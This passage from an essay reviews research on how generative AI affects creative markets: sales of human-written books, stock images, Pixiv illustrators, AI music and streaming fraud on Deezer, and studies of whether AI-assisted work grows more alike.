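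A similar problem affects the figures Rogelberg reports. The number of books with any sales in a quarter rose 19.2-fold and revenue rose 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by a little more than half. But most books sell best when they are new, and the sample went from all new books in its first quarter to mostly old ones by 2026.

Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and that each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books are on sale and average quarterly revenue per book has fallen 74%, from $100 to $26, although new books still come out at the same rate and follow the same sales pattern.

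For a fairer test, Chakrabarty and his colleagues compared novels released in different quarters by what each earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. This gave every book the same amount of time, so the growing number of older titles no longer lowered the average. Revenue per book still fell in seven of the eight genres. It also fell among novels with no AI text, so the decline wasn't simply the result of averaging in a lot of AI books that sold badly.

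The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI had reached that genre last and was least common there, as one would expect if AI books were causing the losses elsewhere. Human-written books also had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service whose members can borrow any book in its catalogue at no extra charge.

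This is decent evidence of dilution, but it isn't proof. The study covers only eight genres, and fantasy may have been in fashion for reasons unrelated to AI. The study also doesn't compare the same authors over time. If the human authors who published in 2026 were less established than those who published in 2023, their books would have earned less anyway.

Chakrabarty's explanation to Rogelberg was that AI titles fill up Amazon's lists of related books, so a little-known author's novel may never appear there. That would be what Sahoo calls selection displacement, but the researchers couldn't see how Amazon's recommendations work.

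### More for readers, less for each author

Reimers and Waldfogel report that AI did not displace established authors, while Chakrabarty and his colleagues report that human-written novels lost income. These findings are compatible because Reimers and Waldfogel measure displacement by the number of books published, not by income. They counted the releases of authors who had started between 2010 and 2022, and found that output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. According to their paper's current abstract, these authors' output without AI stayed stable, so the additional books must contain AI text.

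Authors can release as many books as before but earn less from each one. The hypothetical market of 100 human-written and 150 AI books shows how this can happen while readers gain. In that model, the chance that a shopper buys a given book is that book's contribution divided by 1 plus the sum of the contributions of all the books.

| | 100 human-written books | After 150 AI books arrive | Change |
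|---|---|---|---|
| **Titles** | 100 | 250 | +150% |
| **Readers' surplus** | 0.693 | 0.765 | +10% |
| **Chance of buying a given human-written book** | 0.50% | 0.47% | −7% |
| **Chance of buying a title, averaged over all titles** | 0.50% | 0.21% | −57% |

Readers are better off, and every human author sells 7% fewer copies. Average sales across all titles fall by 57%, but mostly because the AI books sell so little. The separate result for novels without AI text matters because treating the 57% as the loss to human authors would exaggerate that loss eightfold.

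A novelist who earns 7% less has little reason to stop writing, and might publish more to make up the difference. A bigger or longer fall could have a different effect. Novels take time to write, so some of those published in 2025 were probably under way before their authors noticed any change. The count of releases also combines all authors who started in the same month, so it could hide some giving up while others doubled their output.

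Whether human authors have lost sales is still disputed. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ratings per human-written book was roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of sales. A small loss could go unnoticed in their monthly averages, and a loss confined to genre fiction could be hard to detect among 30 categories. Ratings also don't measure price, so human authors might be reaching as many readers as before but at a lower price.

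Repeating the comparison of launch periods for travel guides would help to settle whether dilution is general. AI titles multiplied fastest in that category, so if it is, the fall in revenue for human-written guides should be among the largest. Neither paper covers total spending on new and old books, so it is also unclear whether AI books brought new money into the market or took it from other books.

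### What sales and ratings leave out

Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge that commercial success differs from cultural importance. They think the lack of any effect among the top 200 books suggests a limit to how much AI can help with the most admired work. That is a reasonable guess about 2025, but the most popular books aren't necessarily the best. A difficult novel with 90 devoted readers would count for very little in either study, whoever wrote it.

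Sales also don't show whether buyers knew what they were getting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that Chakrabarty and his colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in any of the AI novels they examined. The surplus formula treats every book sold as worth its price to the buyer, so a reader who later felt cheated counts the same as one who loved the book. The lower star ratings suggest some disappointment, but they come only from readers who left one.

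The estimated surplus does not include the benefit to authors. Schickler had wanted to write a book for years, and finishing one may have meant a great deal to him even if few people bought it. If his book and one of Johns's 445 had two ratings each, they would add the same amount to the estimate.

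## What cheap tools did to images and music

Stock-image sites sell ready-made pictures to people who need one for an article, a website or a leaflet. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 its owner announced that contributors could sell AI images if they labelled them, and put the policy into effect about six months later. The owner didn't allow AI pictures of real brands because of copyright worries, so Goldberg and Lam could compare brand pictures with the rest of the site.

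### A market that can get worse

Unlike the formula that Reimers and Waldfogel used for books, Goldberg and Lam's model includes the buyer's search, so extra images can drive buyers away. Each potential seller decides whether to make an image and whether to use AI, depending on costs and the chance of a sale. Each buyer decides whether to visit the site, looks at one image chosen at random, and buys it if it suits them. The chance that a buyer visits is

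average chance that an image suits + β × share of potential sellers who take part

where β stands for how much buyers like having a large choice. More images attract buyers, and worse images put them off.

Suppose there are 400 potential buyers, 200 potential sellers with one image each, and a β of 0.4. Before AI, 100 sellers take part and each image has a 25% chance of suiting whoever sees it, so 180 buyers visit and 45 of them buy. AI then brings in 100 new sellers and drives out 20 old ones. If the AI images suit buyers as often as human-made ones, 244 buyers visit and total sales rise to 61. If they suit buyers only 10% of the time, total sales drop to 35. Sales of human-made images fall from 45 to 27 in the first case and to 23 in the second.

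### What happened to the stock images

To find out which case was closer to the truth, Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as "Starbucks", using a method called difference-in-differences. If new images rose by 50% under the ordinary terms and by 10% under the brand names, the researchers would attribute the extra growth to AI. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and they had mostly done so before the announcement.

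Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates for the same policy change.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **New images per month** | +119% | +136% |
| **New images made without AI** | −20% | −15% |
| **Active artists** | +88% | +47% |
| **Active artists working without AI** | −22% | −29% |
| **Images sold** | +48% | +82% |
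| **Images sold that were made without AI** | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction and Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025) give smaller rises, of 78% for images and 39% for sales. These figures appear to be log changes that the introduction presents as percentages. The table shows them properly converted to percentages.

Sales grew while the share of new images that sold fell by about five percentage points, much as in the first case of the example. The size of the growth is uncertain because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that any sale happened in the image's first month. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the overall rise shrank to about 13%. Sales of human-made images still fell by roughly a third, so the crowding out is more certain than the size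 of the growth.

Some of the crowding out began before any AI image could have competed. In the six months after the announcement, new images fell by 11%, almost entirely because artists who didn't use AI uploaded less. "How can we compete?" one of them asked on a contributors' forum. Some artists may also have switched from making images of tennis balls to making images of Starbucks cups, which would make the fall in images under ordinary terms look bigger than it was. After a check meant to limit that problem, the estimated fall in human-made images was about 13%.

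According to the 2025 abstract, small niche markets are particularly at risk, but the estimates are more mixed. Output of human-made images fell by about 13% in the smaller markets and 25% in the larger ones, although the share of those images that sold dropped further in the smaller markets. Output also fell somewhat less for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable, which photographers can get more easily than people using image generators.

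### Whether quality and variety rose

Goldberg and Lam also report that quality went up. They trained a program on sales from before the policy to estimate how likely a picture was to sell, and used that estimate as a measure of quality. New images gained 0.45 points on an average of 49.4, less than 1%. In the 2026 abstract, which is based on new measures, the gain is 10% overall and 2% for images made without AI.

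Goldberg's explanation to Waikar, that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave", is probably too simple. "Good" here means similar to images that used to sell, so a photographer with unusual tastes would score badly. Sales of human-made images also became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests to Goldberg and Lam that some of those who left had been selling a fair amount.

The evidence on variety is weaker still. The 2025 paper measured variety by converting each image into numbers describing its content, calculating how far each new image was from the market's old average, and looking at how widely those distances varied. The introduction says variety rose by 28–35%, but the estimates in the results come to about 6%. Among images made without AI, variety fell by about 4%. The 2026 abstract doesn't repeat the claim that variety rose. It describes the AI images as "heavily concentrated",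 which may limit their value to buyers, and says artists working without AI moved into niches.

Images in a market can become more varied overall even when the new ones closely resemble each other. If a few people are spread around a room and twenty more crowd into a far corner, people's distances from the middle of the room vary more, although the newcomers are standing close together. Goldberg and Lam saw roughly this pattern when they mapped a few markets. The AI images mostly filled, densely, areas that earlier pictures had left empty. Buyers got some new kinds of picture, and a great many of each.

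### Illustrators who draw for fans

Few people get attached to stock photographs. Works that people care about are easier to find on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Much of what its artists post is fan art of characters from series such as *Pokémon*, and viewers bookmark the pictures they like.

On 3 October 2022 an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used the launch as their test in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*. By November AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the program couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. They therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, choosing people who had posted before the launch and following them until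 March 2023.

Relative to the comic artists, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer works. The fall was 14.3% among those who mostly linked their posts to places where they sold things, and about 15% among the most productive 1%. The less productive half uploaded 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped this half with sketches or details, but say this is speculation. Fewer than one in 200 established artists switched to posting mainly AI work.

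Illustrations also lost attention. Each received about 30% fewer bookmarks per month than it would have if it had kept pace with comics. Illustrators whose usual subjects attracted the most AI pictures responded by avoiding the descriptive tags AI users favoured, and by drawing characters from more series.

The launch also brought in newcomers. In the first six months, 23,145 new illustrators posted mostly AI images, about seven times the number of established illustrators who switched. They averaged 15 posts a month, compared with three for other newcomers. But nearly five times as many new illustrators, 109,495, posted mostly work made without AI in the same period.

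Kim and colleagues' counts give a rough measure of how long newcomers stayed active. From first post to last, those who used AI averaged 1.9 months and those who didn't averaged 1.6. AI users don't seem to have given up any faster, though the data end too soon to show who was still posting a year later. Some of the AI users may also have been experienced artists opening a second account.

### Cutting back without being outcompeted

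Photographers may upload less because their work is used to train AI, as well as because of competition. In 2020 Unsplash, a free photography site, released 25,000 of its images for training commercial AI. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2024) compared the photographers whose work was in the dataset with similar ones whose work was not. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a later summary of the research, the first group later uploaded about 40% fewer new images and was more likely to leave the site. The gap opened before image generators were widely available and grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar tools made people more aware of the technology.

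Nobody asked the photographers why they cut back, but their behaviour suggests they objected to the training. They were three times as likely as the others to join a paid Unsplash service that keeps images out of AI datasets. Their Instagram activity didn't change, so they had not moved their pictures there. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors.

Kim and colleagues note that this sample came from photographers whose work Unsplash's editors had selected, and think that studies of such people overstate the average effect. Their own results support this, because the most productive illustrators on Pixiv cut back the most. But the supply of admired work may depend more on how professionals react than on the average reaction.

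### Ninety thousand songs a day

The French streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect songs made entirely with AI, and has published counts since early 2025. The 2025 shares come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and LexisNexis. The counts for January and April 2026 come from Music Business Worldwide's *Number of fully-AI tracks uploaded daily (2026)* (2026) and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), which also gives the starting figure of 10,000. The last two rows come from Deezer itself, in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and Wendel's post *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

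| | AI songs a day | Share of uploads | Other songs a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 |
| **Late 2025** | over 50,000 | about a third | 100,000 |
| **January 2026** | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| **April 2026** | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| **June 2026** | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 90,000 |
| **October 2026** | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 90,000 |

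AI uploads grew ninefold while the supply of other music, shown approximately in the last column, stayed about the same. There is no sign here of the retreat that happened on Pixiv and the stock-image site. Some of the other songs may contain AI parts, since Deezer counts only fully generated songs as AI.

AI songs account for 1–3% of plays on Deezer, far less than their number would suggest. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports that Deezer identified 13.4 million AI songs in 2025, equal to about 11% of a catalogue of 120 million (the magazine's own figure of 1% is an error). This is a fairer comparison than their 50% share of uploads, because new songs compete with decades of recordings.

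This is partly because Deezer leaves AI songs out of its recommendations. On Spotify, a fake band called the Velvet Sundown drew many plays in 2025, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026), and The Star mentions other AI bands there with millions of plays. These look like exceptions, since Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

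### Songs that nobody is meant to hear

Wendel reports that up to 85% of plays of AI songs were fraudulent in 2025, and that fraud is the main reason people upload such songs. If that rate still holds, real plays of AI music make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all plays on Deezer. Deezer has an interest in the subject because it sells its detection software to other companies, but it also has the records of who played what.

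The fraud exploits how streaming services pay. A service typically pools its subscription and advertising money and divides it according to plays. A fraudster uploads songs, sets up accounts, and has software play the songs around the clock. A million plays of one unknown song would attract suspicion, but the same number spread over a thousand songs might not. Before AI, the fraudster had to get those songs somehow, but a generator now supplies them in an afternoon. Deezer says it withholds royalties for the fake plays it detects, and in July it announced that it would delete AI songs used for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months.

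Sellers on the stock-image site would lose money by buying their own pictures. Goldberg and Lam give the example of a $30 subscription that covers ten images, with about a third of the fee going to the artists. A seller who bought ten of their own pictures would pay $30 and get back about $10. But a streaming subscription costs the same however many songs the account plays, so a fake account that plays enough songs can earn more than it costs.

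Fraud on this scale makes upload counts an even worse guide to how many people are making music. They also exclude people who make songs but never release them. Kim and colleagues mention that Suno, one of the main song generators, has 25 million users. Deezer receives about 2.7 million AI songs a month, so even if each came from a different Suno user, roughly nine in ten users would have released nothing on Deezer that month.

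Those people may have sent their songs to friends, posted them somewhere else, or tried Suno once and forgotten about it. Fortune describes song generators as tools that let "musical novices" make professional-sounding songs in seconds. That explains why they appeal to beginners but doesn't show how many users are beginners. A survey could settle both questions by asking users whether they had written or recorded a song before, and what they did with the last one they generated.

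### What the two fields mean for the forecasts

McAvan's argument about ownership fits the evidence on images well. Artists rely on unglamorous work like stock photography to pay the rent, and sales of human-made pictures fell by around 30%. On Pixiv, people with something to sell cut back more than hobbyists did. Decisions by the companies that distribute the work also explain much of the difference between images and music. The stock-image site checks submissions by hand, requires labels and lets buyers search for AI pictures, so they can find the useful ones. Deezer keeps AI songs away from listeners who haven't looked for them. A policy change at either company could alter the results within months, even if public opinion of AI stayed the same.

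Pixiv provides the strongest support for Altman's forecast, because thousands of people started posting AI pictures there within half a year. The stock-image results are weaker evidence because Goldberg and Lam counted artists separately under each search term. A photographer who began using AI to supply ten new subjects would add ten to the count, so the rise of 47% or 88% may include few people who had never sold a picture. The music figures neither support nor weaken his case, because they leave out the private songs he cares about most, those with a natural audience of five.

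Hoel's forecast depends on people encountering the imitations. Tens of thousands of songs that only software plays can't wear out anyone's feeling for music. Pixiv comes closer to testing his theory, because AI users copied some series far more than others. For every ten AI pictures per hundred pictures that fans had been posting before the launch, illustrations from that series lost about a further 11% of their bookmarks. This could be because imitation drains the originals of meaning, as Hoel predicts, or because equally devoted fans spread the same number of bookmarks over more pictures. Adding up each series' bookmarks across AI and human-made pictures would help to separate the two explanations. If the total held steady, fans had only divided their attention, but if it fell most in the most imitated series, that would be the first real evidence for Hoel's forecast.

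## Whether assisted work grows more alike

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is a property of a single work, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another.

To see how they can move in opposite directions, imagine ideas as points on a line, with earlier work at 0. Four people work alone and four others use AI.

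| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas** | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| **Novelty (mean distance from 0)** | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Diversity (mean distance between two ideas)** | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Each of the four assisted ideas is more novel than any of the unaided ones, but the four are nearly identical. Someone who judged them one at a time would notice the improvement but not the similarity.

### Many people, one source

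A language model builds its answers from likely words, so its answers to the same request tend to be similar. If thousands of people make that request, many of them get almost the same answer, and a person who asks only once can't tell how common theirs is.

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues cite a brainstorming study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique among people working without AI, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment they cite, each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as those of people using a different tool, but the ChatGPT group's ideas as a whole were more alike. This suggests that the similarity came from sharing a source.

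Much of this research takes its question from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), who gave some writers story ideas from a model. These writers' stories got better ratings than those of unaided writers, but resembled one another more.

*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compared answers written by three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with answers written by people on three kinds of task: very short stories, unusual uses for objects such as a shoe, and slogans for a new smartphone. It divided the diversity of each model's answers by the diversity of the human ones, so a score of 1 would mean the model's answers were as varied as people's. All nine scores were below 1, and the lowest was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans.

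They also estimated what this costs a writer who wants to stand out. In their model, if X other people use the same AI, the writer loses this share of the value of being distinctive:

1 − e^(−XΔ)

Here Δ is how much more alike the AI's answers are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans Δ is 0.331, so one other user reduces a slogan's value to the writer by 28%, and ten reduce it by 96%. I think these percentages are too high, because the formula treats an average similarity score as the chance that two slogans clash. Two slogans can be fairly similar without either spoiling the other. The underlying reasoning is more persuasive. A writer who adopts AI gets a better slogan, while much of the harm from adding one more user falls on everyone else.

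Different instructions can reduce the problem. When Azad and Baten told the models to answer as people with various personalities, diversity rose in eight of the nine cases, and GPT-5.4's score for slogans went from 0.18 to about 0.93. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026) reports a test with human writers. Ten AI personas produced 300 story plots, and people who received some of them wrote stories about as varied as those of people who received none. Switching to a rival company's chatbot may help less. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, describes research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots gave very similar answers.

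### What happens as more people use AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity depends on the share of people who use AI. Call that share x, and pick two works at random. The chance that both are unaided is (1 − x)², the chance that both are assisted is x², and the chance of getting one of each is 2x(1 − x). The average distance between two works is therefore

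(1 − x)² × U + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

where U is the average distance between two unaided works, A the distance between two assisted works, and B the distance between an unaided work and an assisted one. In the example on the line, U is 3.33, A is 0.67 and B is 4.5. If those averages held in a large population, diversity would change like this:

| Share using AI | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
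| **Average distance between two works** | 3.33 | 3.60 | 3.25 | 2.27 | 0.67 |

The first users add variety because their ideas are unlike anyone else's, which may be what happened on the stock-image site. Later users' ideas resemble those of the first users. Variety rises at first only if B is larger than U, meaning that assisted works differ more from unaided works than unaided works differ from each other.

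Nguyen and colleagues had 450 people propose creative hypotheses and 1,800 write stories of three to five sentences. One task was to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested, among other things, that an artist was erasing the stars, that a huge cloud was passing and that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The model gave dark matter as the cause in three of its answers, in the form of a sheet, a living sheet or a living wave.

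When everyone used the same model, diversity generally fell as the share of users rose, and it fell fastest when people copied the model's answer. Average quality generally improved. In this main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the uptake of AI by mixing works from separate groups, rather than observing it. In a smaller test, they let people choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4, and diversity was within 0.03 of the prediction from mixing. The table gives the results of that test, with people working alone set at 1.

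| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A complete answer** | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| **A draft for the person to finish** | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| **Ideas for the person to write up** | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The group that received only ideas had the most AI users, yet its answers were the most diverse. With 50 people in each group, its 5% gain in diversity over unaided work may be due to chance. But in the main experiment too, sets of works were generally more diverse when people wrote the final version themselves. Replacing the single model with five models and a range of personas also raised diversity in most arrangements.

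The ratings in the quality column help explain why people might still choose the least diverse option. Those who were offered a finished answer got the best ratings for the least work, and nobody had asked them to consider what the others were writing.

### Where a person enters the process

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into stages, carried out by a chain of contributors. One contributor planned the story and another drafted it. Then, in each of two rounds, one contributor reviewed the story and the next revised it. Some chains were all people, some were all AI, and in others people took just one of the roles. The study involved 333 people, and the chains produced 427 versions of stories.

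Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. The human stories were far more diverse, scoring 0.53 against 0.19 for the AI stories on a scale where 0 means all the stories are the same. Two separate AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

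Adding people to an AI chain made the final stories more diverse, but how much depended heavily on what the people did. Diversity was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when a person planned, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft and 0.21 when people reviewed. Reviewers could only give advice, which the AI revisers mostly didn't follow. Human drafts started out about as diverse as drafts based on human plans, but they lost more of that diversity as AI revised them. This is probably because AI revisers mostly kept the plot and reworded or elaborated on it, whereas human revisers often cut or changed parts of it.

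Li, Hu and colleagues recommend having a person do the planning, because human revision increased diversity but somewhat reduced creativity. The evidence for that reduction is weak, since the four arrangements did not differ significantly in rated creativity. The comparison of diversity also favoured revision unfairly, because each chain had two human revisers but only one planner. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the exact numbers may be out of date. The gap between people and AI probably remains, since Azad and Baten found one with much newer models.

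### Paying people to be different

People in an experiment often have little reason to stand out, so they may accept whatever the AI suggests. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the loss of diversity for this reason. In two randomised trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant, GPT-5 Mini, as they liked, provided they used it at least once. Half could compete for a bonus for originality, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

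Most people who had the assistant asked it for a complete draft. These first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". But few people submitted them unchanged. They rewrote passages, asked for new versions and added things of their own, which recovered much of the lost diversity. On average, the first drafts were 43% more alike than the submitted texts.

The recovery was incomplete, and in 19 of 28 comparisons the final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people writing alone. In the camera trial, the reward for originality increased the diversity of assisted pitches on six of seven measures. In the smaller story trial, its effect was not statistically significant. Even with the reward, assisted writers' work remained less varied than that of people without AI.

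People who aimed for originality kept using the assistant but copied less from it. In the camera trial, the typical writer rewarded for quality took 87% of the three-word sequences in their pitch from the AI, compared with 67% for the typical writer rewarded for originality. In the story trial, stories by writers who copied little were about as diverse as those by unaided writers. But these writers chose how much to copy, so they may have been more independent to begin with. People with more experience of AI copied more, which makes it doubtful that the problem will disappear with practice.

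Both trials are somewhat encouraging for competitions and for authors who depend on a recognisable voice. Someone like Bill Johns, who tries to publish ten AI-written books a week on Amazon, has a different incentive, because time spent making one book distinctive delays the next.

### Seventy-three websites

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) describes a case in which rewarding originality does not seem to have been enough to keep the work from growing alike. Graduate students built promotional websites for real businesses, mostly with Lovable, a service that turns written requests into working sites. Each student chose a different business, and the choices included taco trucks, a speakeasy bar, wedding photographers and a school in India. The grading rules rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics".

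Boussioux and colleagues used an image-recognition model to compare the 73 homepages. The average pair of pages scored 23 out of 100 for similarity, but the typical page scored 49 with its closest match, and 14 pages scored above 70 with theirs. The most similar pair, at 86, belonged to two unrelated IT consultancies. Another common design, a banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on pages for IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards.

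The study's headline result is that 73 sites amounted to about a dozen distinct designs. This makes the sites sound more alike than they were, because the formula squares the similarity of every pair and adds up the results, so a little resemblance across thousands of pairs lowers the count a lot. If all 73 sites had resembled one another equally, at the average similarity of 23, the count would still have been only about 15. Boussioux and colleagues also had no comparable set of sites from before AI. They cite earlier research showing that websites were already growing more alike after 2007, partly because designers shared the same software libraries.

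The study also offers evidence on why nobody noticed the similarity. A student looking at one attractive page had no way of knowing that a classmate had nearly the same one. When nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked, only 3.4% of their 440 judgements about their sites concerned originality. In a survey of 58 students, those who felt most in control or most satisfied had not made more unusual sites.

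Every group in the study had the reward for originality, so the sites might have been even more alike without that reward. Jo and Raghavan's writers had an advantage because anyone can rewrite a sentence, while someone who can't program or design has to ask the AI for most changes.

### Groups that became more varied

Most of these studies collect works that people made separately. In real culture, people see and respond to each other's work, which can make the results quite different.

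*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared three grids of 25 positions, one filled only by people, one only by GPT-4o, and one by an equal mixture of the two. All the grids started with the same story, about a man named John who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, new contributors picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Altogether, 879 people took part.

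The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first, but they drifted towards words such as "celestial" and "dreams" and became more alike. The mixed group started lower but gained diversity, and was the most diverse of the three by the last rounds. Shiiku and colleagues think people and AI balanced each other, because people kept John and his keys in the story while the AI introduced new material. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues report that mixed groups also overtook AI-only ones in a larger version with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots, described in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*.

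The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) repeats the explanation but gets it backwards, crediting the people with the novelty and the AI with the continuity.

It's surprising that the human-only group was the least diverse on average, since Li, Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone a complete story to elaborate on and counted stories as similar if they shared distinctive words, so people who kept "John" and "cat" lowered their own diversity score. Li, Hu and colleagues gave people only a prompt, so their stories could go in different directions. The mixed group did less well on creativity. Raters gave its stories an average of 2.3 out of 5, about the same as the human-only stories and well below the AI-only average of 3.6, although its ratings improved over time.

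Mixed groups of people and AI have done well at other tasks. They beat both human-only and AI-only groups in a word-guessing game that Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used to study creativity in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. Without people, the models converged on a single strategy in 99% of rounds. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI agents introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 had discovered alone, and it then spread through four later human-only generations.

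### When people narrow the pool themselves

Users of Artbreeder, a site for making images with AI, hold daily "remix parties", where everyone starts from one picture and people build on one another's versions. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. The images became simpler over successive remixes and converged on a few themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

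Users' choices helped reduce the variety of images. Remixes of unusual images tended to be more unusual themselves and to get more likes, but users preferred to remix images that were less novel and less complex. The software presumably played a part too, since it makes some kinds of picture easier to produce than others, and there was no comparison group drawing by hand. But a more inventive generator wouldn't solve the problem if people kept ignoring its most unusual images.

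Records of the board game Go go back far enough to show that play can converge without AI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and many people expected the standard openings to disappear. Professionals began to leave the familiar sequences earlier and more often. Scientific American reported that professionals had studied AlphaGo's moves, developed new strategies and made better decisions as a result.

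In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared this episode with more than four centuries of professional games (over 118,000, according to the preprint). As Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues summarise the results, AI caused only a modest and brief disruption. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Someone comparing only the games of 1980 and 2020 might have blamed AI for a decline that better communication had begun.

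Go is an imperfect guide to art because some openings win more often and sensible players copy them, whereas stories don't win or lose. But a song that gets more plays can attract imitators in much the same way, and recommendation software now has some of the same effect on art that the merging of player groups had on Go.

### Whether the mix decides the outcome

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which people and models are present, in what proportions, and how they are connected. This explains the mixed groups well and fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a variety of models and personas preserved more diversity than a single model.

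Other results are harder to fit with the claim that a group's composition decides how diverse its work is. Jo and Raghavan kept the mix at one person and one assistant, and changed the diversity of the camera pitches by changing the reward. Li, Hu and colleagues' chains ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 depending on the job people did. A defender of the claim could count a person's job, and perhaps the reward, as part of how the group is connected. But if composition includes everything that affects a group, we learn very little from saying that it decides the outcome.

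I think AI's effect on diversity depends on several things, including the mix of people and models. It's too early to say which mix is best. Shiiku and colleagues tried only an equal split in their first experiment, and Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the evidence comes from individuals or pairs. A result from a grid of 25 positions may not carry over to hundreds of millions of people using a few chatbots, especially since most of those people never see what the others made.

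Several of the remedies are easy to implement, such as having a chatbot vary its persona or offer ideas instead of a finished draft. But companies that sell convenience, and their customers, may still prefer the finished draft. People could also go on writing alike even after they stop using AI and no longer benefit from its help.

### Sameness and meaning

Even a large fall in diversity would not show that works had stopped mattering to people. Thousands of blues songs use the same twelve-bar pattern, and listeners who love the blues hear the differences within it. A child may want the lullaby a parent sings even if every other parent in the street sings it too. Readers of romance and crime novels often choose a book because they know roughly what will happen. Variety does not guarantee that people care either, since websites can be completely different from one another and all be dull.

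The similarity scores in these studies can't settle whether assisted works are becoming interchangeable, because they measure overlap in words, subjects or layout. Two wedding speeches might get a high score even though nobody at either wedding would want to swap them.

Sameness matters more for the other half of cultural nihilism, which is whether people still find works worth telling apart. A visitor who sees two nearly identical sites for IT consultancies has little reason to remember which was which. Boussioux and colleagues cite research on product design that found people prefer typical designs at first but unusual ones after repeated exposure. This research supports Hoel's worry better than semantic satiation does, because it is about how much people like something. It would also explain how each assisted work could please its maker while the whole collection became tiresome.

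The experiments so far can't test whether a loss of diversity makes reading less enjoyable, because their raters read only a few stories each. In Li, Hu and colleagues' study, each person read eight, from eight different chains. Researchers could ask one group to read thirty assisted stories written from the same prompt and another group to read thirty unaided ones, then compare how much they enjoyed the last few and how many they could tell apart a week later. If the first group enjoyed the stories more at the start but ended up bored, the loss of diversity would have made reading noticeably worse for them.

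## Whether audiences still care who made a work

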